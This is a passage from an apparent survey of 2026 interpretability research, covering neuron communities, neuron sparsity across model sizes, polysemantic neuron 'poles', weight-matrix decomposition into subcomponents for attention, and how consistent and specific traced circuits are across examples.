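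One community of six neurons across six layers makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Without it, the model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". Shilov and colleagues measured how much the model's output probabilities changed using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. On prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and four neurons that are active on most text, while removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those six layers, gave 0.053.

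Removing any one of the six neurons had almost no effect on the prediction because the others compensated, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. But with all six removed, the average divergence was 4.56, and restoring only the strongest neuron brought it down to 0.68.

Communities explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for random groups. The figure fell to 3.3% when a single community had to explain at least 12 layers. These are lower bounds on how often small groups suffice, because the method covers only the last token and can miss groups that rarely appear in the data. Of the communities the researchers classified, about 42% complete common phrases such as "each other", and only 3.7% retrieve or compute something.

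testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that mechanistic interpretability was originally justified as a way to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. Success on common phrases provides little evidence about such cases.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of many small MLP layers, called experts. When they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, the loss rose by 2.9%. They left intact one expert that processes every token. They say neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

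This result is less encouraging for larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need per token when each model's loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Larger models therefore need a smaller share of their neurons, but explaining one of their predictions involves more neurons.

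Sparse neurons could still be polysemantic. Cammarata argues, in an essay he calls a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence and that most neurons group related things together. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function. The distinction makes sense for gated neurons because their activations can take either sign, adding a positive or negative multiple of their output vector to the residual stream.

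Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron writes as well as what activates it. A neuron always writes along the same line, whatever its inputs. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and the output makes sense for both. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read the output vectors and found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

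That figure addresses only part of the original complaint, since a neuron that always promotes "John" can still be hard to predict from its inputs. Such neurons are still useful in practice. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

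### Splitting the weights instead

Neurons, autoencoder features and transcoder features all describe activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* takes the weights apart instead. Its method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_c^T.

Each subcomponent of a weight matrix reads along one direction v_c and writes along one direction u_c. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows superposition. The method doesn't need a privileged basis, because rotating the residual stream just rotates the subcomponents' read or write directions.

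Many different sums give the same matrix, so training has to select a useful one. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, and training favours sums in which few are important at a time. The model must also give nearly the same output when any combination of the unimportant subcomponents is weakened or removed, including combinations found by searching for the largest change in output. Testing only the removal of all of them together would be too lenient, because two subcomponents that cancel each other out could be removed together without changing the output, even though removing either one alone would change it.

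The researchers applied this method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed were in use, and an average token needed 205. Allowing more subcomponents hardly changed the number in use, whereas transcoders given larger dictionaries kept splitting broad features into narrower ones.

The sparse decomposition is far from exact. With all subcomponents, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the important ones for each token, it was 2.94, about what the original model had achieved after 12% of its training compute. Protection against damaging combinations was also limited. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 when the search for such combinations took 20 steps, but 25 when it took 160.

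The method's most distinctive contribution is to attention, which attribution graphs leave unexplained. Substituting the sums for W_Q and W_K turns a head's score between positions i and j into a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

Σ_c Σ_c′ (v_c · x_i) (u_c^T R_τ u_c′) (v_c′ · x_j).

The index c runs over the query subcomponents and c′ over the key subcomponents. The vectors x_i and x_j are the normalised stream vectors, and R_τ is the rotary encoding for two tokens τ positions apart. The outer factors measure how active each subcomponent is at its position, and the middle factor is a fixed strength for the pair at that distance. All heads in a layer share the reading directions v, but each head has its own part of u.

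The model's second attention layer uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, or 720 possible pairs. One pair is active on almost every token and interacts most strongly at short distances. Leaving it out of the sum removed most of the attention to recent tokens in several heads at once, including the layer's clearest previous-token head. Another pair matches forms of "to be" with an earlier "it". These pairs describe what the QK circuit matches in more meaningful terms than a table of 2.5 billion token scores.

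The method keeps the softmax and the MLP layers' activation functions. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on the sign of their input, much like the two poles of a neuron. The method reconstructed the model better than transcoders with the same number of active units, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both with the same objective.

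### Do the same units recur?

A circuit can be small and faithful on average without describing how the model handles each example. It can also consist of parts the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for both problems in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks including addition, indirect object identification and science questions.

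They traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, taking the top 10% of units. To measure consistency, they calculated the average share of a circuit's units that appear in at least half of the task's circuits. To measure specificity, they removed these recurring units and compared the drop in accuracy with the average drop from removing the other tasks' recurring units. The table gives results for two attribution methods, RelP and EAP-IG, the latter based on integrated gradients.

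| Units | Attribution method | Recurring share of each circuit (median) | Extra drop on the circuit's own task (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and whole MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and whole MLP layers are consistent but barely specific, because different tasks rely on largely the same MLP layers. Removing one task's circuit therefore hurts performance on other tasks almost as much as on that task. Circuits that use individual neurons are specific but inconsistent. Replacing neurons with learned features helped little in Gemma 2 2B, where circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

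The low consistency of neurons may not contradict the findings of Arora and colleagues, because the circuits differ greatly in size. Ten percent of the neurons in these models is about 23,000 to 35,000, so even 4% of a circuit that size is roughly a thousand neurons, several times more than the 200 that sufficed for subject-verb agreement. Removing the recurring neurons also hurt performance on most tasks more than removing the same number of random ones. A small, stable core could therefore exist inside a much larger set of neurons that varies from example to example. On indirect object identification, however, removing the recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged.

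Li and Subramani also found that the two attribution methods select mostly different neurons. For the same task, only 16% of the neurons that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. One possible reason is the kind of redundancy Shilov and colleagues found, where several small sets of neurons can each preserve a prediction. Two methods could then find different circuits that both pass a faithfulness test, so high faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit is unique.
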